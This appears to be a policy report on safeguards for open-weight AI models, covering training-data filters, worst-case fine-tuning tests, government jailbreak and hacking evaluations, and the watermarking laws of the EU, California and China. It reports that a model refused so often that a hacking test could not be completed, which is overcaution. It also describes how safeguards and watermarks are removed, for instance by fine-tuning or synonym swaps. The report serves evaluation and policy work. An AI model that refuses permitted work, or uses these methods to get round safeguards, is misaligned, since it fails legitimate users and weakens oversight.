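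Hackers need to read code, find mistakes in it and understand how networks and operating systems behave, and programmers need the same abilities to fix those mistakes. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks from the training data, but the model would still learn most of the skills needed for hacking from textbooks, manuals and public code. It can also improve after pretraining by practising on automatically marked programming tasks, which involve no documents to filter.

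The medical experiments give an idea of the likely side effects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering and suppression raised the error by 4.09 points on medical questions, 0.59 on biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, and only 0.16 on general subjects. The closest subject to hacking is programming, which is one of the main reasons people use these models. A developer might accept a model that is slightly worse at biology, but would lose customers if it were noticeably worse at programming.

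### Testing a deliberately weakened copy

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can still find out what the model would do without them before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology copy could browse the web, so the test also covered information that wasn't in the model's weights.

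OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability, a level at which the company's own rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the company's own training methods didn't achieve this. The copies with weakened safeguards did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that level. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

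This is a better basis for a decision than testing the refusals of the original model, since attackers will remove those. It still gives only a lower bound on the danger, because somebody may find a better way to modify the model. The result also becomes outdated, as an attacker in 2027 can use training methods and data that OpenAI didn't have in 2025.

The method works only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for when an advanced model is safe to release openly. A shared standard would have to specify how much money and skill testers should assume an attacker has, and which results should stop a release. Smaller developers would also need help, since few have OpenAI's expertise in training models.

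### What official testers found

Governments have begun to test open-weight models after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute, examined the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a mixed verdict on its safeguards:

- The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks.
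- It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.
- It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.

The problem of dual use may explain why the hacking results differ. The attack-building tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. A model that refused them all would also obstruct defenders, as safety restrictions did at Hugging Face.

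CAISI's comparison with American models covers more than the weights, because it tested those models with their providers' filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers. It also left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so the results are a lower bound on what someone could do with a modified copy. No official tester has published a test of GLM-5.2 with weakened safeguards like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

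GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI's biology results were less extreme, which shows how much the outcome depends on the choice and wording of tasks.

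Later in July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It was held back by its limited ability instead. TechInformed reports that it gained full control in none of 41 tests on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

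Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the company did not respond to a reporter's request for comment in June, before CAISI had finished its work. There is no known public reply from Z.ai to CAISI's findings, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the results, plans to improve the safeguards or considers them sufficient.

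Official results can also arrive too late to be useful. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government.

### What developers could share

Developers could share the cost of much of this work. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and their models, including an unfiltered one for comparison, and other researchers have already built on them. *Bergson* (2026) fine-tuned a filtered model on sensitive biology and traced its new knowledge to individual tokens. Removing those tokens cut what the model learned by about 20 times as much as removing random ones. A tool like this could help developers build filters that keep more of the harmless text.

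The same tool could help an attacker find the most useful text. This is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A filter's makers have to specify what is dangerous, and the more precise their specification is, the more it helps an attacker decide what to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore did not release the documents they had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues also withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code.

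A vague blocklist is safer to publish but makes a worse filter. Anyone can guess that a blocklist on biological weapons includes "pathogen", so publishing that word reveals nothing, but removing every document that contains such words also removes a lot of good science. Developers could publish broad categories and keep the details private. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is working towards a standard definition of high-risk biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with three levels of risk, which could help developers agree on what to exclude.

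A trained classifier reveals less than a list because its criteria aren't written out in its weights. But anyone with a copy can run it on a public archive of web pages and collect whatever it flags. A central body could keep the classifier on its own servers, but developers would then have to send it trillions of tokens of training data, which many treat as a trade secret. Giving copies to approved developers is more practical, though each copy increases the risk of a leak. Similarly, researchers must apply for access to the biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used.

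Suppression during pretraining is harder to share safely because it requires the dangerous documents themselves. Every developer that uses it has to keep text they would otherwise delete.

Test results are the easiest to share. CAISI publishes its scores on sensitive biology but keeps the questions private, which also prevents developers from training models on them. Common methods would make such scores easier to compare. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, says a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks is open for public comment until February 2027.

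A shared data filter has to reach developers before pretraining starts. Filtering the data afterward doesn't change a finished model, and retraining a large one would cost far more than the filter.

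## Laws that require marking, and how they reach open models

Developers can choose whether to filter their training data or build a watermark into their weights, but China, the European Union and California now limit part of that choice by requiring marks on AI-generated content. China's rules took effect in September 2025, and the other two followed in August 2026. All three are aimed mainly at companies that run a model for their users, and they treat published weights differently.

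### The European Union covers systems but not bare models

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the *provider*, whoever offers an AI system under its own name, free or for payment. If the system generates images, audio, video or text, the provider must make a detector available and mark the output in a form that software can read. A *deployer*, a business or professional that uses the system, must tell people when it publishes a deepfake or AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

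Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people in the EU use their system's output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, make an exception for foreign providers who don't offer their system in the EU and couldn't have foreseen that its output would be used there. They also exclude source code from the marking duty.

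The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences from its other rules, but not from Article 50. A bare model, however, is not a system. It becomes part of one when somebody adds what people need to use it, such as an interface. The difference decides who is responsible for a picture made with Flux:

- Black Forest Labs must mark pictures that customers generate on its own service.
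- A start-up that downloads the weights and builds a portrait app is the provider of that app, so it must mark the app's pictures. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) stresses that a company can't pass on this responsibility by using someone else's model.
- Black Forest Labs has no duty under Article 50 for the weights it publishes. The Commission only encourages model developers to build in marks.
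- A person who runs the weights at home for private purposes has no duty to label the result. The guidelines apply this exemption even to deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity.
- A social network that shows the picture is not a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require it to.

Article 50 may not apply to anyone when a person generates a deepfake at home from bare weights and posts it. Other laws may still apply, including those on defamation, intimate images and the duties of large platforms. Whether Article 50 applies is less clear when a developer publishes weights with a ready-to-run program, since the package may count as an AI system.

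A provider or deployer that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the requirement to mark output until 2 December for systems already on the market. That extension has now ended, and it never covered new systems or the labelling of deepfakes.

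### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as that is technically feasible, but doesn't say which marks meet the standard. A voluntary code published on 10 June 2026 gives more detail, and the European Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to prove to the authorities that their own methods are good enough.

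The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs to have both a signed provenance record and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still reads old marks. A signatory that closes down without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities. News organisations, researchers and civil society groups can use detectors for free, with no limit on volume. Signatories may not sell or promote tools for removing marks.

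The code's requirements are much lighter for open models. Signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for a system or model under an open licence, they need only advise against removal in the documentation. They must also protect their signing keys, except where a system runs on the user's machine and can't keep a key secret. Model developers "are encouraged" to include a watermark, a term the code uses for optional measures.

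According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training, but the drafters later dropped this. The experiments with fine-tuning and merging give a reason for caution, because a developer can hardly guarantee a mark that ordinary users remove by accident. However, the change also means that a developer who publishes an unmarked model complies with the code as fully as one who spends money on a durable mark. The code therefore does not change the pay-offs for model developers in the earlier example.

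The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part on marking. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two European developers of open-weight models, Black Forest Labs and Mistral. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither are Stability AI and Hugging Face. The developers of the strongest open-weight models have therefore made no public commitment to this standard, though a company can comply without signing.

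### OpenAI's watermark for text in the EU

OpenAI has said that it will mark text in the EU in response to the AI Act. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed OpenAI's text watermark as an unreleased research project. OpenAI announced the change on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which describes text watermarks and their detectors as early technologies with significant limitations. Researchers will get access to the detector first.

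ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI will automatically apply its watermark, textGrain, to text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. API customers anywhere in the world can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026).

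OpenAI's text watermark is fragile in the company's own tests. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives. The code requires a watermark from 200 tokens up, so about one in five marked passages of that length goes undetected even if nobody edits it. The detector catches 92% of 400-token passages, but only 17% after someone replaces a quarter of the words with synonyms.

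Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts of 400 tokens each, of which 500 are watermarked ChatGPT output, and the detector's false positive rate is 1%. If nobody has edited the texts, the detector flags 460 of the 500 and 95 of the others, so 83% of its flags are right. If the senders have swapped a quarter of the words, it flags 85 of the 500 and the same 95 others, so more than half of its flags are wrong. These errors are a good argument for the clause in the code that lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, but that restriction also prevents most people who receive a marked text from checking it.

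None of this reaches people who run gpt-oss themselves. The company can switch the mark on by region or by customer, so its servers almost certainly add it.

### A ban that requires safeguards

Besides postponing a deadline, the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and general image generators that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because their provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Breaking one of the AI Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover.

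The regulation's precautions against misuse may matter more for open models than the marking rule. Those named in its introduction include cleaning the training data, refusal training, and filters on prompts and outputs. They have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A provider that learns of misuse must respond in a way that is reasonable for its method of release, and the text gives open-source release as an example of such a method.

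How strict this is depends on what counts as a significant modification. Deleting a filter from a downloaded program takes one line of code, so a provider that relies only on such a filter would have a weak case. Fine-tuning takes more effort, but makers of deepfake variants routinely do it with a few dozen pictures. If a court treats fine-tuning as a significant modification, a provider of an open system can comply with safeguards that determined users will soon remove. If it does not, few open image generators could comply, because trained-in safeguards have done badly in tests. Cleaning the training data is the precaution most likely to satisfy either reading.

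### California makes marking a condition of the licence

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) became law in September 2024. In October 2025, AB 853 amended it and delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The act applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is available in California and has more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to language models such as Kimi and DeepSeek when they produce only text.

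A provider that meets the threshold must offer a free public detector, give users the option of a visible label, and put a hidden disclosure in every file, whether the user wants one or not. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier, or link to a web page that does. It must also be very hard to remove.

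A mark in a model's weights is unlikely to meet every requirement on this list. Stable Signature, for example, gives every picture from a model the same string of bits. The string can identify the developer and the version, but it can't record a picture's creation time or give it a unique identifier. Separate code has to add those details, and the user of an open-weight model controls that code.

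The act tries to deal with this through licences. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the marking function. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

Revoking a licence over a missing watermark works well enough between two companies that have signed a contract, but it fits open release badly. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable and let anyone change the software, so a provider that uses one cannot revoke it when a watermark is missing. The provider could write its own licence with a marking clause, but the release would then no longer be open source in the strict sense. The EU's code avoids this conflict by asking only for a note in the documentation.

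Revocation doesn't recall a downloaded copy either, and the developer seldom learns what users have done to theirs. The developer is most likely to find out when somebody publishes a modified version under an account name or a commercial app sends out unmarked pictures. The rule may deter people who do these things, because they have something to lose, but it won't deter an anonymous user who makes fakes at home.

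AB 853 therefore adds duties for intermediaries. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers model weights or source code for download to Californians must not knowingly make available a generative system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. This is the most direct duty on model hosts in any of the three regimes. Its reach will depend largely on how courts interpret "knowingly" and how they apply the rule to bare weights, since in most image generators separate code writes the disclosure. A cautious host might ask uploaders to state how a model marks its output, or generate a few sample pictures and run a detector on them.

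From the same date, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance records that follow a recognised standard and tell users what they find. They also must not knowingly strip those records if they can technically avoid it. The September 2026 upload test suggests that several platforms do not yet meet these requirements. From 2028, camera makers must offer signing on new devices.

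Providers and large platforms that break the act face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is small for Google or Meta but ruinous for a volunteer project. The state can seek a court order and its legal costs against a licensee that removes the marks.

### China makes platforms check

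China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025. These took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets the technical details. The measures apply to online services that generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes.

A service must attach two kinds of label. The first is visible or audible, such as a line of text at the start of an article or a spoken notice in a recording, and applies to content that could mislead the public. On a picture, the height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. The second is hidden in the file's metadata and contains a statement that AI made the content, the service's name or code, and a number assigned to the content. The agencies also encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them.

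A platform where people publish content then has to read the metadata and label the post according to what it finds:

1. If the metadata contains the hidden label, the platform tells viewers that AI generated the content.
2. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI was involved, it tells them that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If it finds neither, but detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

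In each case the platform adds its own name and a number to the metadata for the next site to read. This design is more ambitious than the EU's because it treats a missing mark as a reason to look further, while Article 50 requires nothing of platforms. The third step risks publicly marking a genuine photograph as suspect, because detecting "other traces" means guessing from the content itself.

Users can ask a service for content without the visible label. The service may agree if it explains the user's duty to label and keeps a record of the requester's identity for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file. A film studio can therefore get images without the visible label, but not anonymously, and the authorities can trace a fake to the person who requested it. Californian law, by contrast, bars a provider's detector from disclosing personal data found in a file.

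The measures also require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to declare it, and they forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or offering tools for doing so. Someone who makes a deepfake at home with an open-weight model and posts it on a Chinese network without declaring it therefore breaks the rules, whereas in the EU the same person may be exempt. The measures leave penalties to existing laws on cybersecurity and online services.

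China's marking rules have no separate provision for published weights. A Chinese company that runs DeepSeek's model for the public has to label the output, and app stores must check that the apps they list can do so. But DeepSeek can publish weights that carry no mark, and the rules don't bind a user in Brazil who downloads them. So although Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and China's marking rules are the oldest of the three, those rules do little for people abroad who receive the models' output.

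| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2026 (older systems: December 2026) | August 2026 (hosts and platforms: January 2027) | September 2025 |
| Who must mark | Providers of generative systems | Providers with over a million monthly users | Online services that generate content |
| Text covered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Provider must offer the option | Default for content that could mislead |
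| Published weights | Outside the duty unless part of a system | Licence terms and a duty on hosts | No separate rule |
| Private person who posts a fake | Exempt from labelling | No general labelling duty | Must declare it |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other laws |

### How many generators marked their output

The best baseline is *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025), which examined 50 of the most widely used AI image generators shortly before these laws applied. It checked for visible labels, metadata and watermarks, and grouped the systems by how each provider got its model. Some companies had trained their own, some used another company's model through an API, and others had built on an open model or made one available on Hugging Face.

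Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) marked their images adequately, and 8% had a specific label for deepfakes, according to figures cited by the newsletter writer mvidmar (2026). Marks were most common at large companies that trained the model and ran the product themselves, and much rarer among apps that had put their own name on someone else's model.

That difference matters for the EU's choice to leave out bare models. Many of the apps ran on the same few models, so a few developers could have marked much of the market's output by building a durable mark into their weights. Instead, the law makes each app's maker responsible, including many with few employees and no knowledge of watermarks. App makers can comply using free tools, but only if they know about the duty and make the effort.

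Later evidence suggests some improvement among the best-known tools. The Future of Life Institute's comparison in July 2025 found image marks at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but none at three other leading developers. In the September 2026 upload test, 11 of 17 files (65%) had a verifiable record. The two samples are too different to show a trend, because the later one covered ten popular tools and left out the small apps that did worst in 2025. The grace period for older systems was also still running in September. Nobody has published a comparable audit from after 2 December.

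### Why the law goes through hosts

Governments can enforce marking rules more easily against companies that host models than against people who run them. A host has a registered company, employees, a bank account and a log of uploads, so a government can find, inspect and fine it. People who run models on their own graphics cards are harder to find, and police would have to search millions of private computers to check whether they had deleted the marking code. A rule for hosts requires only a few companies to change their procedures.

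A host can also act on a model before anyone uses it. Civitai held most of the deepfake variants in the Oxford researchers' sample, so the company could in principle remove most of them from public view.

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images that depict real people, sexual or not, although no law required it to. Its card payment processor had stopped serving the site because of its sexual content, and Civitai said the payment firms it hoped to work with required the ban. Years of complaints from researchers and journalists had led only to narrower restrictions. A payment company can force such a change quickly because it needs no court and no proof, which also makes it a worrying regulator. The ban removed innocent portraits along with abusive ones, and nobody outside the companies involved could appeal against it.

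In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models deleted under the ban to Hugging Face, often under names that hid whom they depicted. Hugging Face's consent rule covers such models, but the site relies heavily on reports from users, who won't report a file they can't recognise. Civitai had held over 34,000 variants tagged "Celebrity" a few months earlier. The counts aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the models did not move to Hugging Face. Some will have gone to private groups, where no host's policy applies.

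A national law had a different effect the same month, when Civitai blocked visitors from Britain rather than pay to comply with the country's Online Safety Act. British users could still reach the site through a VPN, though less conveniently, and the block did not protect British victims from users elsewhere. Small sites may respond to California's rule for hosts by blocking Californians. Hugging Face, an American company with many Californian customers, can hardly do the same, so the rule will have its greatest effect on the host that most developers use.

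### Could one mark satisfy all three?

No single mark is enough for a developer that sells an image generator in California, the EU and China. California and the EU's code both accept a record that follows C2PA's standard, and the same record can hold the details that California lists. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, finds that C2PA records can also hold the more detailed information that the EU's code encourages. The code also requires a watermark, while China requires its own metadata field and, in many cases, a visible label.

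One file can carry all of these if the software adds them in the right order. It has to draw the visible label and embed the watermark first, since both change the pixels. It then writes the Chinese metadata field and signs the record last, because any other order risks changing something the signature covers. The Chinese field also has space for an optional code that protects its integrity.

When the file reaches a Chinese platform, the platform has to add its own name to the metadata. If the signature covers that part of the file, the record will then fail checks abroad unless the platform also signs a new one with a certificate that foreign checkers trust. From January, California will forbid large platforms to knowingly strip the original record, but adding a line that invalidates it isn't the same as stripping it. An agreement on which part of the file platforms may write to would solve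 this with little effort.

A shared watermark is harder to achieve for text. The EU requires an invisible watermark in text, China relies on visible notices and file metadata, and California requires nothing. Even within the EU, there is no common text watermark. Information Age reports that Anthropic's is a version of Google's SynthID. OpenAI has built its own for text but uses SynthID for images and audio.

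Under the EU's code, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, in at least one of several ways. They can let a shared checker send queries to each company's detector, or run a joint detector that any signatory may join. They can also put a *signpost* in each file, a simple public mark that identifies the right detector. Running only that detector would produce fewer false alarms than running twenty detectors on every text. A Californian or Chinese platform could read the same signpost.

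When people run a model at home, the only mark likely to be present is one built into the weights. It could name the developer and the model and serve as a signpost. By itself, it would not meet the two-layer standard in the EU's code, supply the time and number that California requires, or replace the metadata that China requires. A developer that builds one in today gets little legal credit anywhere. Without agreeing on anything else, regulators could change that if each accepted a tested mark in the weights as meeting part of its own rule.

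## What rival governments can share and what they have agreed

A regulator that accepts a foreign developer's watermark has to trust the tests of that watermark. Trust is lowest between the United States and China, which would also gain the most from it because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, while American companies make the strongest closed ones and own many of the largest hosts and platforms. But rival governments have shared safety technology before, including for nuclear weapons.

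### Tools that build confidence

In diplomacy, *confidence-building measures* are steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to predict, such as a hotline between capitals or an invitation to observe a military exercise. Most are voluntary, so governments can start with small ones without negotiating a treaty.

In 2023, OpenAI and a security research group at Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), propose hotlines, incident sharing, joint testing, provenance records and watermarks.

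Provenance records and watermarks could matter most in a crisis. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. A government that sees a video of a rival's general ordering an attack may have very little time to decide whether it is real. If both sides routinely sign their official statements, each can at least check whether a statement came from the other.

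The participants expected resistance from small developers, who may not be able to afford the tools, and from companies, which may fear annoying customers. States often prefer operations that nobody can trace to them, so a government that plans to spread fake videos abroad won't mark those videos. But a state can sign its own diplomatic statements without waiting for anyone else, as Britain has begun to do in its trial of signed records.

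Shoker and colleagues also explain why companies often publish safety research while keeping other work secret. Research that makes a model safer is largely separate from research that makes it more capable, so a company can share a watermarking method without losing its lead.

A later workshop, held in Beijing in December 2024, dealt directly with open models. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University hosted it with the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. The resulting statement calls for common incident reports, fewer barriers to joint research, and tests of open models that even countries with strained relations could trust. ITIF's *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (2024) quotes the think tank's director, Daniel Castro, as saying that countries competing for leadership in AI "do not need to compete on developing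 the foundations for AI safety".

The statement is weak evidence of what governments would accept. Its participants are anonymous, and some may disagree with parts of it. It also doesn't mention watermarks, provenance records or filters. Its demand for trusted tests is still relevant, because all these tools depend on such tests.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Whether cooperation is safe depends on what the parties share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks:

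- **Advancing AI everywhere.** Some safety research makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved but also more useful.
- **Helping the rival catch up.** A leading country may lose part of its advantage through joint work.
- **Revealing secrets.** A study of how AI might attack a power grid could require details of the grid's defences.
- **Giving the rival an opening for harm.** A partner could hide a back door in a jointly built system or misuse shared computers.

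They then assessed four areas of research for these risks. Verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols (written procedures and standards) looked less risky than shared infrastructure and methods for testing models. Standards mostly record what both sides already know, but methods that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities could help a rival develop them.

Bucknall and colleagues classify watermarks and C2PA records as verification, and programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs as infrastructure. They do not rate the tools individually or discuss filters on training data. The table below extends their approach to individual tools, but the ratings are not theirs.

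| What governments would share | Gain in AI capability | Secrets revealed | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking methods | Almost none | None, if developers keep their keys | A rigged detector |
| Provenance standard | None | Very few | Control over whose signature counts |
| Output filter | Small | Some, for weapons and hacking | Back doors, evasion and censorship |
| Data filter | Small for the method | Many, if it includes the removed text | A guide to dangerous material |

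### What each tool would give away

*Watermarks* are among the easiest tools to share if governments share the method but not the key. Researchers have already published the code or the mathematics for most of the methods described earlier, so a rival learns little from a joint project. Under a sensible agreement, governments would share training methods, tests and a common signpost format, and each developer would keep its own key secret.

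A *provenance standard* is also safe to share, since it works only if everyone can read it. The danger is that whoever controls it may use it for their own ends. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests, citing Chinese efforts in telecommunications, but they add that such misuse is the exception. With C2PA, the concern would apply to American companies, which are prominent in the coalition that manages the trust list.

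The passport system may offer a way around this. The chip in a modern passport carries a digital signature from the country that issued it, and each country runs its own signing authority. Border officers check signatures from rival states every day, using public keys that governments exchange, partly through a United Nations agency. Provenance checkers could accept both a Chinese and a Western list of signers and show which list a signer is on. They could also drop a signer that broke the rules. In 2015, for example, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new web certificates from CNNIC, a Chinese authority, after a company it had certified issued unauthorised certificates for Google's sites.

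The risk of sharing *output filters* depends on their subject. A filter for fraud or sexual images contains few state secrets, but one for biological weapons may show what a government's experts worry about. Shoker and colleagues propose that laboratories share datasets of requests that a model should refuse. American export rules complicate this because they restrict some weapons-related information even when the purpose is safety. Many laboratories therefore test their models using only information that the rules don't restrict.

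Governments could share tests of filters more safely than the filters themselves. According to Bucknall and colleagues, comparing monitoring systems doesn't seem to carry the same risks as comparing the dangerous abilities of models. With a common set of prompts about fraud in English and Chinese, for instance, each country could choose its own filter and publish the filter's score.

*Data filters* are the hardest to share. The two-stage method for biology is already public, but the removed documents and a precise list of hazards are as risky to give to a rival as to publish. A government's list of hacking hazards might also reveal which software flaws it knows about. Rivals could safely exchange the general method, its cost and the test scores of the finished models, and each draw up its own list.

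### What Trump and Xi agreed

Official talks between the two countries began before the current leaders' agreement. Their governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

US-China AI talks under President Trump began within the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the next round will be in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said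 they would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

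Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

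The Shenzhen summit took place, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The leaders may have treated their own meeting as the next round, or officials may have met privately. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two Xinhua accounts and Bessent's reported remarks do not mention watermarks, provenance records, filters or open-weight models. The planned exchange on testing is the closest to these topics. It could include tests of safeguards on open models, but nobody has said that it will.

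### What an incident channel could do for open models

A warning about an open model can help even though copies already downloaded can't be recalled. If Chinese testers discovered that a released model could break into a common type of server, they could alert American defenders before criminals noticed. Hosts could also stop offering the model.

This works only if both sides agree on when to use the channel. In mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Participants in the 2023 workshop also could not settle which misuses count as an incident, or how to report one accurately without exposing private data and trade secrets.

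A channel can also fail for political reasons. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary. Some researchers suggested that Chinese officers see such openness as a disadvantage, while another suggested that they fear blame for reporting a mistake. Routinely exchanging small technical warnings might make officials more willing to answer a serious one.

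### A wider but looser declaration

On 9 November, ten days before the Shenzhen summit, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

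The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Without the two governments, it can't settle which tests or signatures each would accept from the other. The companies' absence matters for watermarks because Google and Meta run two of the main systems for marking images. Smaller countries may still find the Paris Call useful for agreeing on incident reports that the larger ones could adopt later.

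### Openness and control in China

Open models serve several Chinese interests. American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, so Chinese companies can't easily run their models for users abroad on their own computers. Open models help them win those users anyway, because anyone who downloads a model such as Kimi supplies the hardware to run it. The models also give Chinese manufacturers and local governments cheap tools, and they make China look generous to countries where American companies charge for theirs.

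Xi endorsed openness in July 2026 but paired it with security. He made a similar case in Shenzhen, urging other leaders to keep trade and technology development open, according to Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Because Xi paired the two, officials can cite openness to defend the next release or security to delay it.

Webster, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, sees signs of tighter control. Beijing could tighten control further without a new kind of law, because it already restricts exports of some technologies. It added the algorithms behind personalised recommendations to its list of restricted technologies in 2020.

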